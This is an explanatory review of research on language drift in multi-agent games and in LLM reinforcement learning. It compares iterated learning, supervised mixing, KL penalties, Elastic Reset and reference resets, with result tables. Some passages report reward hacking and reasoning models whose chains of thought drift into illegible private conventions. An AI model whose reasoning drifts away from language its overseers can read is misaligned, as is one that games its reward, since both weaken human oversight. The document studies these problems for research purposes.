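If α is zero, SSIL is the same as SIL. Lu and colleagues expected the supervised term to keep the teacher's messages close to human English while the student still trained on one consistent loss. The human data therefore affects the student only by influencing which words the teacher writes.

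SSIL's German score was similar to S2P's and SIL's, and its English didn't collapse. It finished with the highest English BLEU and the best NLL of all the methods. Its RealNLL was lower than SIL's, but S2P's was lower still. This order makes sense if greedy messages are part of SIL's problem, because an SSIL student still learns from them, whereas an S2P sender trains directly on human sentences throughout.

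SSIL's final lead over S2P in English is partly due to S2P's collapse, so it doesn't show which method was better at 100,000 steps. The runs also ended only about 50,000 steps after S2P collapsed, so SSIL might still have failed with longer training.

Combining the methods also has drawbacks. SSIL requires the human data throughout training, so it lacks one of SIL's main advantages. An SSIL run took 24 hours, the same as S2P, while a SIL run took 18. SSIL also requires tuning α in addition to the three phase lengths. The best α was 0.5 for SSIL and 1 for S2P.

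### Mixing human data into the teacher's messages

Lu and colleagues also tried a simpler combination called MixData. The teacher trains on the task alone, as in SIL, and the student then learns from the teacher's messages mixed with some of the human pretraining data.

MixData was unstable and very sensitive to the proportion of human data. Lu and colleagues write in one place that MixData can match SSIL after heavy tuning, and in another that its best configuration still falls short. They suggest that a student removes irregularities by finding the patterns in its training data, and that mixing two kinds of language disrupts this.

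In MixData, the student learns from both machine-written captions and human translations of talks in the same short imitation phase, whereas in SSIL it learns only from captions written by one teacher. MixData's student sender never trains on the task loss, so the difference between talks and captions may cause problems even without a conflict between task reward and human data.

### What conflicting gradients do to an update

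To explain S2P's collapse, Lu and colleagues compared the gradients of its two losses. Each gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, and can be treated as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The researchers tracked this cosine for the sender, with α set to 0.5. Early in S2P training, it fluctuated around zero, then began to trend negative when the English collapsed. The pattern was the same with α set to 0.7. With SSIL, the cosine didn't trend negative and the English didn't collapse.

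A two-weight model shows why a negative cosine could do harm. Each loss has an arrow, its negative gradient, which points in the direction that lowers that loss fastest. The update is the sum of the two arrows, with the human-data arrow multiplied by α. For a small step, the progress on each loss is proportional to the dot product of its unweighted arrow with the update.

| Case | Task arrow | Human-data arrow | α | Update | Task progress | Human-data progress |
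|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right angles | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | (2, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| Conflict | (2, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 1 | (1.2, 0.6) | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Conflict, larger α | (2, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 2 | (0.4, 1.2) | 0.8 | 0.4 |

When the task and human-data gradients are at right angles, each loss falls as fast as it would without the other. In the second row, the cosine between them is −0.8. Progress on the task slows from 4 to 2.4, and progress on the human data becomes negative, so the update makes the model worse at human English even though the loss includes human data. This happens because the task gradient is twice as long as the human-data gradient and dominates the sum.

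Doubling α makes the human-data progress positive again but cuts task progress to 0.8. Raising α in the translation game had a similar effect. *CORD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that reweighting one of the losses changes the size of the conflict but never its sign.

### Did the conflict cause the collapse?

Lu and colleagues say the evidence favours their hypothesis but concede that the exact mechanism is unclear. The cosine and the English score changed at about the same time, which doesn't show that one caused the other. The decline in English could even have caused the change in the cosine. If the English broke down for some other reason, the human data would produce a strong gradient back towards English, and the task gradient might then oppose it.

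The cosine between the two losses' gradients can also be negative when training goes well. At the minimum of a weighted sum of two losses, the weighted gradients cancel, so unless both are zero, they point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1. A shift towards negative values may therefore mean only that the model is nearing a compromise between the losses. The early values near zero aren't very informative either, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

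*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) reports late conflicts of this kind in networks that learn several image tasks at once. They often became more frequent towards the end of training, but the loss kept falling and they didn't harm the final model. Their number also changed with the learning rate and batch size.

In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, which Lu and colleagues cite for their hypothesis, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue that a negative cosine between gradients isn't harmful by itself, since the summed gradient is still the right direction for lowering the total loss. They argue that conflict does damage only when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. A step of ordinary size then lowers the dominant loss less, and raises the other loss more, than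 the gradients predict. Lu and colleagues reported the angle between the gradients but not their relative sizes or the curvature, so their measurements can't show whether S2P met those conditions.

They suspect the conflict comes from the data. S2P's supervised loss uses translated talks, while its task loss uses image captions, and word frequencies differ between the two. Talks might often include phrases like "I think" and "you know", while captions often describe what people are wearing or standing near. Both losses change the same small network, so an update that improves it on captions can make it worse on talks.

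This mismatch can't by itself explain when the collapse happens, because it is present from the first step and the English doesn't collapse for another 150,000. The SSIL teacher also trains on talks and captions together without showing the same trend. One difference is that the algorithm discards each SSIL teacher after only a few thousand steps, so the collapse may need a long, uninterrupted stretch of training on both losses. A direct check would be to give S2P the dataset's human translations of captions and see whether its English still collapses.

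Another test would remove only the conflict between the gradients. Yu, Kumar and colleagues designed PCGrad to do this. Whenever two gradients have a negative cosine, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other. In the second row of the table, the update would become (0.72, 1.56), giving progress of 1.44 on the task and 0.36 on the human data. If S2P trained this way still collapsed, conflict would be an unlikely cause. Lu and colleagues report no such experiment.

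Similar corrections have had mixed results elsewhere. Yu, Wang and colleagues trained language-model agents on both task reward and guidance from a teacher model. In one training log, the reward and teacher gradients conflicted in 48.2% of pairs. Removing the part of the teacher's gradient that opposed the reward gradient raised success rates in five of six comparisons, by 1.5 to 15.9 percentage points, and lowered the sixth by 0.3. Each result came from a single training run.

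*CGL* (2026), a method for models that operate graphical interfaces, corrects conflicts between a supervised loss and a reward-based one. It trims the supervised gradient because the reward-based gradient helps the model keep its old skills. In S2P, the human data serves this purpose, so the same reasoning would favour trimming the task gradient.

The image experiments are less encouraging for PCGrad. On pictures in six styles, Royer and colleagues got 46.8% accuracy by averaging the losses and 42.8% with PCGrad, although they note that methods like PCGrad weren't designed for that setting. On face photographs, the two methods were nearly equal. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding the losses, with standard regularization, matched or beat more complex methods in both supervised and reinforcement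 learning. They suggest that many of those methods work partly as regularizers. If PCGrad did stop S2P's collapse, researchers would also need to try ordinary regularization before concluding that the conflict had caused the collapse.

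## How do they compare with KL penalties and periodic resets?

KL penalties and periodic resets can limit drift without human data during the game, and both did better than SIL in later tests. But the team that ran those tests never got SIL to work, and the KL penalty failed in the SIL paper's test. Nobody has compared a working version of SIL with a well-chosen KL penalty.

### The two directions of KL divergence

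Let *P* be the agent's distribution over messages and *Q* the human one. In an appendix, Lu and colleagues show that several remedies for drift amount to making one of the two KL divergences between them small. The first splits into two sums:

KL(*Q*‖*P*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) log *Q*(*x*) − Σ *Q*(*x*) log *P*(*x*)

The first sum contains only human probabilities, so the agent can't change it. The second is the cross-entropy on human messages, so S2P minimizes KL(*Q*‖*P*) alongside the task loss.

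The other direction splits in the same way:

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log *P*(*x*) − Σ *P*(*x*) log *Q*(*x*)

Here both sums depend on the agent. The first is the negative of the agent's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over different messages, so minimizing the divergence rewards variety. The second is the average log-probability that *Q* gives to the agent's messages, so minimizing the divergence also rewards writing what people would probably write. Lee and colleagues' language-model term was a reward of this second kind.

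S2P needs examples of human messages but no model of *Q*. A penalty on KL(*P*‖*Q*) does require such a model, to score whatever the agent writes, but no more human data once the model exists.

They also penalize different faults. Suppose people call a piece of furniture "sofa" 60% of the time, "couch" 39% and "seat" 1%, so *Q* = (0.60, 0.39, 0.01). One agent has adopted "seat" as a private word, and another uses "sofa" almost every time.

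| Agent | *P* (sofa, couch, seat) | KL(*P*‖*Q*) | KL(*Q*‖*P*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private word | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 3.82 | 2.25 |
| Overused human word | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.44 | 1.13 |

Both directions of KL penalize the private word more, but for different reasons. KL(*P*‖*Q*) is larger because the agent keeps writing "seat", which people rarely use. In KL(*Q*‖*P*), "seat" contributes almost nothing, and the penalty comes from the agent's neglect of "sofa" and "couch".

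Under KL(*P*‖*Q*), the second agent's penalty is less than an eighth of the penalty for the private word. Under KL(*Q*‖*P*), it is half the penalty for the private word, and nearly all of it comes from the missing "couch". This fits S2P's good RealNLL in long translation runs.

Dropping the entropy part of KL(*P*‖*Q*) favours narrow usage even more. The average log-probability under *Q* is −4.22 for the agent with the private word, −0.56 for the one that overuses "sofa", and −0.72 for an agent that matches human usage exactly. A language-model reward alone therefore still discourages the private word, but it favours repeating the most common human word over matching human usage.

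### Why SIL fits neither form

A SIL student's imitation loss has the form KL(*Q*‖*P*), except that the teacher replaces the human speakers, and the teacher's language changes every generation.

SIL therefore has no fixed reference. If a student picks up "seat", the next teacher starts out with "seat", and neither agent's loss rises as a result. A fixed penalty on KL(*P*‖*Q*) with weight β would add 3.82β to the agent's loss for as long as the agent kept the word. But the penalty would also discourage useful changes, such as learning the vocabulary of captions.

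### The KL test in the SIL paper

Lu and colleagues tried a penalty on KL(*P*‖*Q*) in the translation game, with a language model trained on MS COCO captions as *Q* and β set to 0.1. It did worse than plain self-play on both the task score and the language score. They attributed this to the penalty's entropy term, since encouraging the sender to explore can make drift worse. When they removed that term and kept only the language-model reward, both scores rose above those of plain self-play, but the English still drifted more than with SIL.

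This was a weak version of the KL penalty. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) gives the usual objective, which is to maximize the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β KL[*P*(·|*x*)‖*Q*(·|*x*)]

where *x* is the input, *y* the agent's output and *r* the reward. Both distributions depend on the same input, and *Q* is usually the model from which training started. In the translation game, that would be the pretrained sender, which reads the French sentence and gives high probability to translations of it.

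The caption model has no access to the French sentence. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a thousand captions. The penalty is then zero for a sender that picks among them uniformly at random, whatever the French sentence means, and log 1,000, or about 6.9, for a sender that always writes the one correct caption. With such a reference, the entropy bonus rewards the sender for ignoring its input, which could explain why the full penalty did more harm than good.

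The choice of β is another problem. Lu and colleagues plot only 0.1 and write that other values gave no better results, without listing them. Noukhovitch and colleagues later tested a range of weights in their own version of the game, also with an English-only language model, and only 0.1 failed outright. They used a different gradient method, so the numbers may not transfer, but 0.1 could well have been too high. Lu and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence against this particular reference but little evidence about the standard penalty.

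### A penalty towards the sender's own average

In their 2022 workshop paper, Noukhovitch and colleagues used a reference that does read the French: a moving average of the sender itself. If θ stands for the sender's current weights and θ̄ for the averaged ones, each training step also updates the average:

θ̄ ← (1 − η)θ + ηθ̄

When η is close to 1, the averaged copy follows the sender slowly. The sender writes an English message, and the penalty is the KL divergence between the sender's word probabilities and those of the averaged copy.

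The method is based on the view that the sender drifts because noisy optimization makes its updates erratic. The penalty resists sudden changes but protects less against slow, steady drift, because the reference drifts too.

### Elastic Reset

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, kept the moving average but used it as a place to return to. Training runs as normal while the average follows along. Every *n* steps, the algorithm does two things:

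1. It replaces the model's weights with the averaged ones (θ ← θ̄).
2. It sets the average back to the initial, pretrained weights (θ̄ ← θ₀).

Resetting the model to its pretrained weights would undo the drift but also erase most of what it had learned about the task. Resetting it to the average erases less of that learning, but the average also drifts, so the second step resets the average to the pretrained weights.

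If the training algorithm uses a value function, a network that estimates how much reward to expect, Elastic Reset does not reset it. The model then relearns the task with better reward estimates than it had the first time. In a separate test, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that training with a frozen value function reached the same reward with more drift.

The second step should make no difference in the translation game if the average is updated after every training step. With η at 0.99, the average mostly reflects the last few hundred training steps, and the resets were 23,000 steps apart, so nothing measurable of the pretrained weights is left in it by the next reset. Leaving out the second step indeed gave the same English score and a German score only 0.1 points lower. The second step did help in a sentiment task, although the same arithmetic applies, so the average may have moved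 more slowly there than the formula suggests.

### Comparing whole curves

The 2023 paper also argues for comparing methods differently. Researchers usually train every method for the same number of steps and report the final scores, but that number is arbitrary, and in practice developers stop training before the drift becomes serious. Final scores also can't rank two methods when one does better on the task and the other drifts less.

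Noukhovitch and colleagues instead plot the least drift each method achieved at each level of task performance, using checkpoints from throughout training. If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, that method is better at any level of drift a developer can accept. The curves still depend on settings such as β, and using them to pick a checkpoint requires measuring drift during training.

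### Results in the translation game

The two papers tested the translation game with recurrent networks like those in the earlier studies, and with six-layer Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The scores are BLEU, averaged over five runs.

| Method | German, recurrent | English, recurrent | German, Transformer | English, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained pair | 18.0 | 32.6 | 23.8 | 36.2 |
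| Frozen sender | 25.1 | 32.6 | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Plain self-play | 30.3 | 30.0 | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| SIL | 24.3 | 27.7 | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| S2P | 28.5 | 32.9 | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Language-model penalty | 30.2 | 31.5 | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| KL to moving average | 29.8 | 32.6 | – | – |
| Reset to pretrained weights | – | – | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| Reset to moving average | – | – | 32.9 | 36.3 |
| Elastic Reset | 30.0 | 32.6 | 33.0 | 36.3 |

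Elastic Reset keeps all of the pretrained sender's English and scores within 0.3 points of plain self-play on German. The KL penalty towards the moving average does almost as well with recurrent networks. The 2022 paper also tested it with Transformers, where it again had the best combined score, but shows those results only in plots.

S2P also protects the English but lowers the German score by one to two points. The language-model penalty barely lowers the German score, but it leaves about half of the drift with recurrent networks and most of it with Transformers. The penalty's reference was again an English-only model, this time trained on the English side of the TED talks, so these experiments didn't test a penalty towards the pretrained sender either.

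The timing of the Transformer runs helps Elastic Reset a little. Training ended at 50,000 steps, only 4,000 after the second reset, so the English had little time to drift again. But the curves of English against German scores don't depend on when training stopped, and they show that Elastic Reset had the best English at every German score it reached.

Resetting the sender to its pretrained weights also worked fairly well, whereas a similar reset in SIL had made the task score level off. The difference may be that only the sender was reset, so the receiver kept what it had learned and could guide the sender's retraining.

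SIL did worse than a frozen sender on both scores, and its English score varied widely between Transformer runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Noukhovitch and colleagues report working with SIL's inventors for many months and tuning the settings extensively. SIL relies on student senders doing better than the teachers they imitate, but they never saw this happen. They suspect this is because they used different pretrained models.

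That is a serious practical weakness of SIL, since a method that works only from certain pretrained models is hard to rely on. But the table compares the other methods with a failed reproduction. SIL's gain in German in the original experiment was 0.6 BLEU points larger than Elastic Reset's with recurrent networks, and neither method lost any English. The two teams started from different models and calculated BLEU differently, so this gap doesn't show that either method is better.

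### Film reviews and technical answers

The other two Elastic Reset experiments didn't include SIL or S2P as baselines. Both experiments did include the standard KL penalty, with the initial model as the reference, so they test resets against a stronger baseline than the translation game did.

In the first, the 117-million-parameter language model GPT-2 had to complete film reviews as positively as possible. A second network scored the sentiment from 0 to 1. Perplexity on real reviews measured drift, with lower perplexity meaning less drift. The main baseline was PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL penalty. The other was NLPO, a variant of PPO that restricts the model to words to which an older copy of it assigns high probability.

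| Method | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.489 | 32.45 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.596 | 33.45 |
| NLPO | 0.558 | 33.12 |
| Elastic Reset | 0.611 | 33.32 |

The final scores of PPO and Elastic Reset are too close to tell apart, given standard errors of 0.02 on sentiment and 0.23 to 0.40 on perplexity. Elastic Reset has a clearer advantage in the curves of drift against reward, where it drifts less at every reward level. Raising the KL coefficient β improved PPO's curve but slowed its training. Elastic Reset used a hundredth of PPO's β and was much less sensitive to its value. Even with no KL penalty, Elastic Reset matched PPO's best results.

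Elastic Reset beat both simpler resets in this task. Returning to the average worked better than returning to the initial weights at low rewards, because the model lost little progress, but worse at high rewards, where drift was the bigger problem.

The second experiment trained LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, to answer technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites. The reward came from a model that had learned to predict, with 64% accuracy, which of two answers users upvoted more. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, was used to check whether the model had lost skills.

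| Method | Gain in reward | Perplexity | HumanEval, first try | HumanEval, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0 | 4.43 | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.81 | 4.62 | 7.8% | 10.7% |
| Elastic Reset | 0.96 | 4.57 | 11.0% | 13.0% |

Training with PPO lowered the model's first-try programming score by almost a third, while training with Elastic Reset didn't lower it. Both used the same β, 0.02, so the resets probably account for the difference. At low rewards, though, Elastic Reset was no better than PPO or slightly worse. The paper reports the spread across three reward models but not across repeated training runs, so chance may partly explain the programming scores.

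### Moving the reference instead of the model

More recent work often resets the reference model instead of the model being trained. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, with a small KL penalty. As training went on, the penalty came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. The researchers therefore replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model, and cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients, whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving.

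The clearest evidence comes from the first reset. Performance on coding problems had dropped sharply when the first run continued, but after a reset with otherwise unchanged settings, validation scores kept improving. Several later resets coincided with new data, changed rewards or more samples per question, so the effect of those resets alone is unclear.

Elastic Reset returns the model towards its starting point, whereas a reference reset accepts all the drift so far and starts counting again from zero. A short calculation shows how much this can let through. With a fixed reference, the distribution that best balances reward against the KL penalty is

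*P*(*x*) ∝ *Q*(*x*) exp[*R*(*x*) / β]

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak et al., 2022) discusses this link between penalized training and matching a target distribution. If *P* becomes the reference and training runs to its optimum again, the exponent doubles. After *i* rounds, the result is the same as training once to the optimum with the original reference and a penalty of β/*i*.

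In the furniture example, suppose "seat" earns two points more reward than the other words and β is 1. With a fixed reference, the agent would use "seat" 7% of the time no matter how long it trained. With a reference reset after each round, the share would be 7% after the first round, 36% after the second and 80% after the third. After that, the penalty would discourage the agent from going back to "sofa".

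Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derived the β/*i* rule in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but found that resets did more than weaken the penalty. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a separate reward model to compare the results with reference summaries. Resetting the reference model at regular intervals raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β matched this. Resets also raised the win rate of two of the other three models, by 8 and 16 percentage points, and made almost no difference to the third.

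Their explanation is that long training between resets moves the model to regions where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward, and where the reward model is more accurate. They then tried to produce this effect directly by adding a training term that penalizes large gradients. On a set of general instructions, that term beat both a fixed KL penalty and reference resets at all three model sizes, while resets beat the fixed penalty at only one.

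Neither study compared reference resets with Elastic Reset or SIL, and both measured success mainly by answers or preferences. Drift in wording may not matter much for a model that solves equations, but resetting the reference is risky when people have to read the messages, unless something else keeps the language close to human language.

### What each method needs

| Method | Human data during task training | Reference model | Extra training | Extra memory |
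|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2P | Yes | None | Supervised updates | The dataset |
| SIL | No | None | Imitation and receiver adaptation | Teacher copies of both agents |
| KL penalty | No | Fixed, usually the initial model | None | The reference |
| KL to moving average | No | The average | None | The average |
| Elastic Reset | No | Optional | Recovery after each reset | The average and the initial weights |
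| Reference reset | No | Replaced during training | Often longer training | The reference |

A KL penalty is the simplest to add, but a reference model has to score every message, which takes up GPU memory and adds computation to every step. S2P doesn't need a reference model, but it does require keeping the human data and continuing to train on it, which takes a lot of computation with large models.

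Noukhovitch and colleagues describe SIL as relatively compute-intensive because of its imitation phase, but that phase added little time in the original translation experiments. Tuning the lengths of SIL's three phases is a larger burden. Elastic Reset also needs tuning, though less of it, because its results depend on when the resets happen. Its inventors chose the interval by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting.

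Elastic Reset itself adds little overhead. The average can be stored in ordinary memory, and for LLaMA-7B it covered only the small set of added weights that were being trained. But in all three tasks Noukhovitch and colleagues combined Elastic Reset with a KL penalty, so they still had to run a reference model.

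## Do these methods carry over to large language models?

No study appears to have tested SIL, S2P or SSIL by name on a large language model, so nobody knows yet whether they carry over. Lu and colleagues ended their first SIL paper with a plan to try the method on complex dialogue tasks, but all known tests of it use small networks. Zhu and Griffiths discuss SIL in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), but only as earlier work. The remaining evidence is by analogy, from theory about drift in reasoning models and experiments with training methods that resemble SIL or S2P.

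### Drift in a model's reasoning

Many large language models now learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes out its reasoning (the chain of thought) and then answers a question. A program checks the answer, and the reward depends only on that check. The chain of thought therefore corresponds to the message in a sender-receiver game, because it affects the reward only through the answer. The same network is both sender and receiver, so no one else has to understand the message.

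*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a mild example of language drift from the Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. It also cites a 2025 study by Jose, who found that leading reasoning models sometimes write illegible passages in otherwise valid reasoning. Removing those passages considerably lowered performance, so the models were probably using them.

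Sullivan and Koller define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = average over questions *x* of KL[*P*(·|*x*) ‖ π(·|*x*)]

Here *P* is the probability that people would write a given chain of thought and answer, and π is the model's probability for the same pair. Nobody can calculate *P*, but the proofs only require it to be fixed. S2P's supervised term minimises the KL divergence in this direction, and RealNLL estimates it up to a constant.

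Rewarding only the answer puts no upper limit on drift. To prove this, Sullivan and Koller imagine a model that always writes the chain of thought people are least likely to write, followed by the correct answer. They blend it with the original model, giving the original a weight of 1/(*n* + 1). As *n* grows, the reward never falls below its starting level, but every other chain of thought becomes less likely. Drift grows by about log(*n* + 1), which is 6.9 when *n* is 999. The proof does not show that ordinary training will produce unlimited drift.

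Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset limits how far a model can drift from human language, provided that training never raises the model's cross-entropy on the data. Under that condition, the model can't move arbitrarily far from the data, which is a fixed distance from human language. The limit may be very large. It depends partly on how well the initial model fits the data, and partly on the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the dataset.

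### Does limiting drift limit reward?

Sullivan and Koller prove that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher reward. They conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable without giving up some performance, but the proof doesn't fully support this because their definition of drift includes changes in the answers as well as in the wording.

Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time. If drift is measured only on the answers, a model that is right 99% of the time has a drift of 0.14, and one that is right 99.99% of the time has a drift of 0.60. As the model's error rate approaches zero, drift grows without limit, even if its reasoning is in perfect English.

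For tasks that people usually get wrong, Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model wrote the usual faulty reasoning and then gave the right answer, the reasoning would no longer mean what it appears to mean. But the model could instead write correct reasoning in ordinary words. Their definition would count this as drift because people rarely produce such reasoning for those tasks, even though they could follow it.

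They haven't tested this theorem experimentally and acknowledge that it doesn't show how much a given cap would reduce the reward. But in Lee and colleagues' translation game, rewarding good English improved the German.

### Tests on three small models

Sullivan and Koller trained three base models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They trained each model five times with reinforcement learning and five times with supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's worked solutions.

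They estimated drift by cutting each chain of thought off at ten points and having three other models guess the answer from each fragment, without seeing the question. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. In the table, a negative gap means reasoning was less legible after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Legibility gap, best checkpoints | Legibility gap, similar accuracy |
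|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2% | 32% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1% | 24% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20% | 63% | 79% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Llama and Gemma drifted more under reinforcement learning, but Qwen didn't. Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to how new the task was to each model. Before training, Qwen often answered correctly but then invented further questions, so its last answer was wrong. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems, and Sullivan and Koller argue that searching for new behaviour also produces new language.

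Copies of Llama and Gemma trained with reinforcement learning were also worse at following each other's reasoning than copies trained with supervised learning. The separate runs had apparently drifted in different directions, much as sender-receiver pairs trained separately develop different private conventions.

The explanation depends on a single contrasting model, Qwen, which differs from the other two in more than its skill at maths. The drift was also mild. For example, in a problem about a $100 grooming bill, Llama called the bill "the total cost of the dog". The legibility test may penalise reasoning that reaches its result late, and in several printed examples the reinforcement-trained Llama began by restating the facts of the problem.

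### What the proofs suggest about SIL

Sullivan and Koller don't discuss SIL, so applying their results to it is an inference. A SIL student trains on messages that stay fixed for one generation. This resembles supervised fine-tuning, so the student's drift should be limited within that generation. But the messages come from a teacher trained on task reward, and the teacher's drift has no such limit. If each teacher is further from human language than the last, each student can drift further too.

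Suppose people call a piece of furniture "couch" 39% of the time, while three successive teachers do so 20%, 5% and 1% of the time. The ratio of human to teacher probability rises from about 2 to 8 to 39, and the limit on the student's drift rises with it. The proof doesn't rule out this pattern. In practice, SIL relies on keeping task training short to prevent it, and SSIL also trains the teacher on human data.

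The proof also assumes that the training data gives every possible text some probability, but a greedy teacher writes only one message for each observation. Every other human wording has zero probability, so the limit becomes infinite and guarantees nothing. Sampling the teacher's messages at random would satisfy the assumption but let more private words into the training data.

### DeepSeek-R1 compared with SIL

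*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek built a reasoning model by alternating rounds of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The first round closely resembles a generation of SIL.

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using rewards for correct answers and the required format. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Only a weak KL penalty kept its language close to that of a reference model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Sullivan and Koller aren't sure that such mixing counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too.

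According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), DeepSeek then sampled reasoning from R1-Zero, filtered it heavily and fine-tuned the original base model on what remained.

| Step | SIL | First round of DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pretrained student | DeepSeek-V3-Base |
| Task training | A copy plays the game for *k*₁ steps | R1-Zero trains for 10,400 steps |
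| Samples | The teacher's greedy messages | R1-Zero's chains of thought |
| Selection | None | Heavy filtering |
| Imitation | The student trains for *k*₂ steps | The base model trains on the filtered samples |
| Afterwards | A new copy becomes the teacher | The fine-tuned model itself trains on reward |

The biggest difference is in the last step. In SIL, the sender that the researchers keep never trains directly on task reward. DeepSeek kept a model that had just been through reinforcement learning, so no later student could remove habits the model picked up in that stage.

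The next round used far more data. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports about 600,000 reasoning samples, all with correct answers, and 200,000 other samples drawn from an earlier model or its training data. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says the fine-tuning started from the reinforcement-trained model that generated the reasoning samples. If so, the model learned from its own selected output, with no separate student. Restarting from the base model would instead resemble the version of SIL that Lu and colleagues tried and rejected.

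DeepSeek published scores for each stage. IF-Eval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| Base model after first fine-tuning | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| After second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| Final model, after more reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.3 |

The first student followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored 18.9 points lower in mathematics, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the fine-tuning set. The second round of imitation improved both scores. A model can therefore pass on most of its reasoning skill through samples, given enough of them. These scores don't measure how closely the wording resembled human language, so they can't show whether imitation removed private conventions.

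To address language mixing, DeepSeek added a reward during reinforcement learning rather than relying on imitation. The reward equaled the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. It made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. The final model could still mix languages when users wrote in a language other than English or Chinese.

### What a filter adds

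A SIL student imitates every message the teacher writes, including those that led to failure. DeepSeek's correctness filter removes the failures, so the student learns from better solutions. However, the filter still keeps correct solutions that use a private convention.

An invented example shows how. Suppose a teacher uses a private term in 30% of its solutions, and gets 80% of those right, compared with 60% of the rest. If the student sees only correct solutions, the term's share rises to

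(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 36%

Suppose the filter instead keeps solutions that a different model can follow. If that model can follow 20% of the solutions with the private term and 90% of the rest, the term's share falls to about 9%. To reduce drift, a filter has to test whether an outsider can understand the text, because testing only the answer may favour private language.

Guo and colleagues tested a filter closer to the second kind in chains of language models trained on their own text for ten generations. A larger model scored each passage on whether the model could answer questions from it, whether it was consistent, and whether its meaning survived summarising. The next generation trained on the best 70%. A second set of chains used a random 70%, and a third used everything.

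The researchers measured how regularly similar meanings went with similar sentence structures. The score started at 0.41. After ten generations it had fallen to 0.31 without a filter and 0.33 with the random filter, but risen to 0.48 with the quality filter. The researchers confirmed the quality filter's effect using an evaluator from another model family.

This supports the idea that selection matters more than passing on less text. But human writing scored only 0.43, so the filtered text had become more regular than human language. Irregular verb forms also declined by 15.3%, compared with 42.7% without a filter. The filter was better at preserving structure than English itself. The experiment also had no task reward that would encourage the models to develop private conventions.

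### Keeping human data in the mix

S2P has a close relative in InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). InstructGPT trained on a reward that predicted which responses people would prefer. In one version, called PPO-ptx, OpenAI also kept training the model on ordinary pretraining text. Leaving out the KL penalty, the loss was

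*L* = −reward + γ × cross-entropy on pretraining text

This is the weighted sum used in S2P, with γ in place of α. According to *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the extra term is meant to reverse drops in performance on standard language tests. Human raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 both with and without the term. Unlike S2P, InstructGPT's training had no second agent and used human text that wasn't specific to the task.

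The formula also suggests a limit on drift when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the total loss ends no higher than it began, cross-entropy on the human text can rise by at most the gain in average reward divided by γ. That gain can't exceed 1, so when γ is 0.1, cross-entropy can rise by at most 10.

This is simple arithmetic, not a result from either paper. It applies only to text similar to the human data, so it wouldn't rule out a collapse like the one in S2P's captions.

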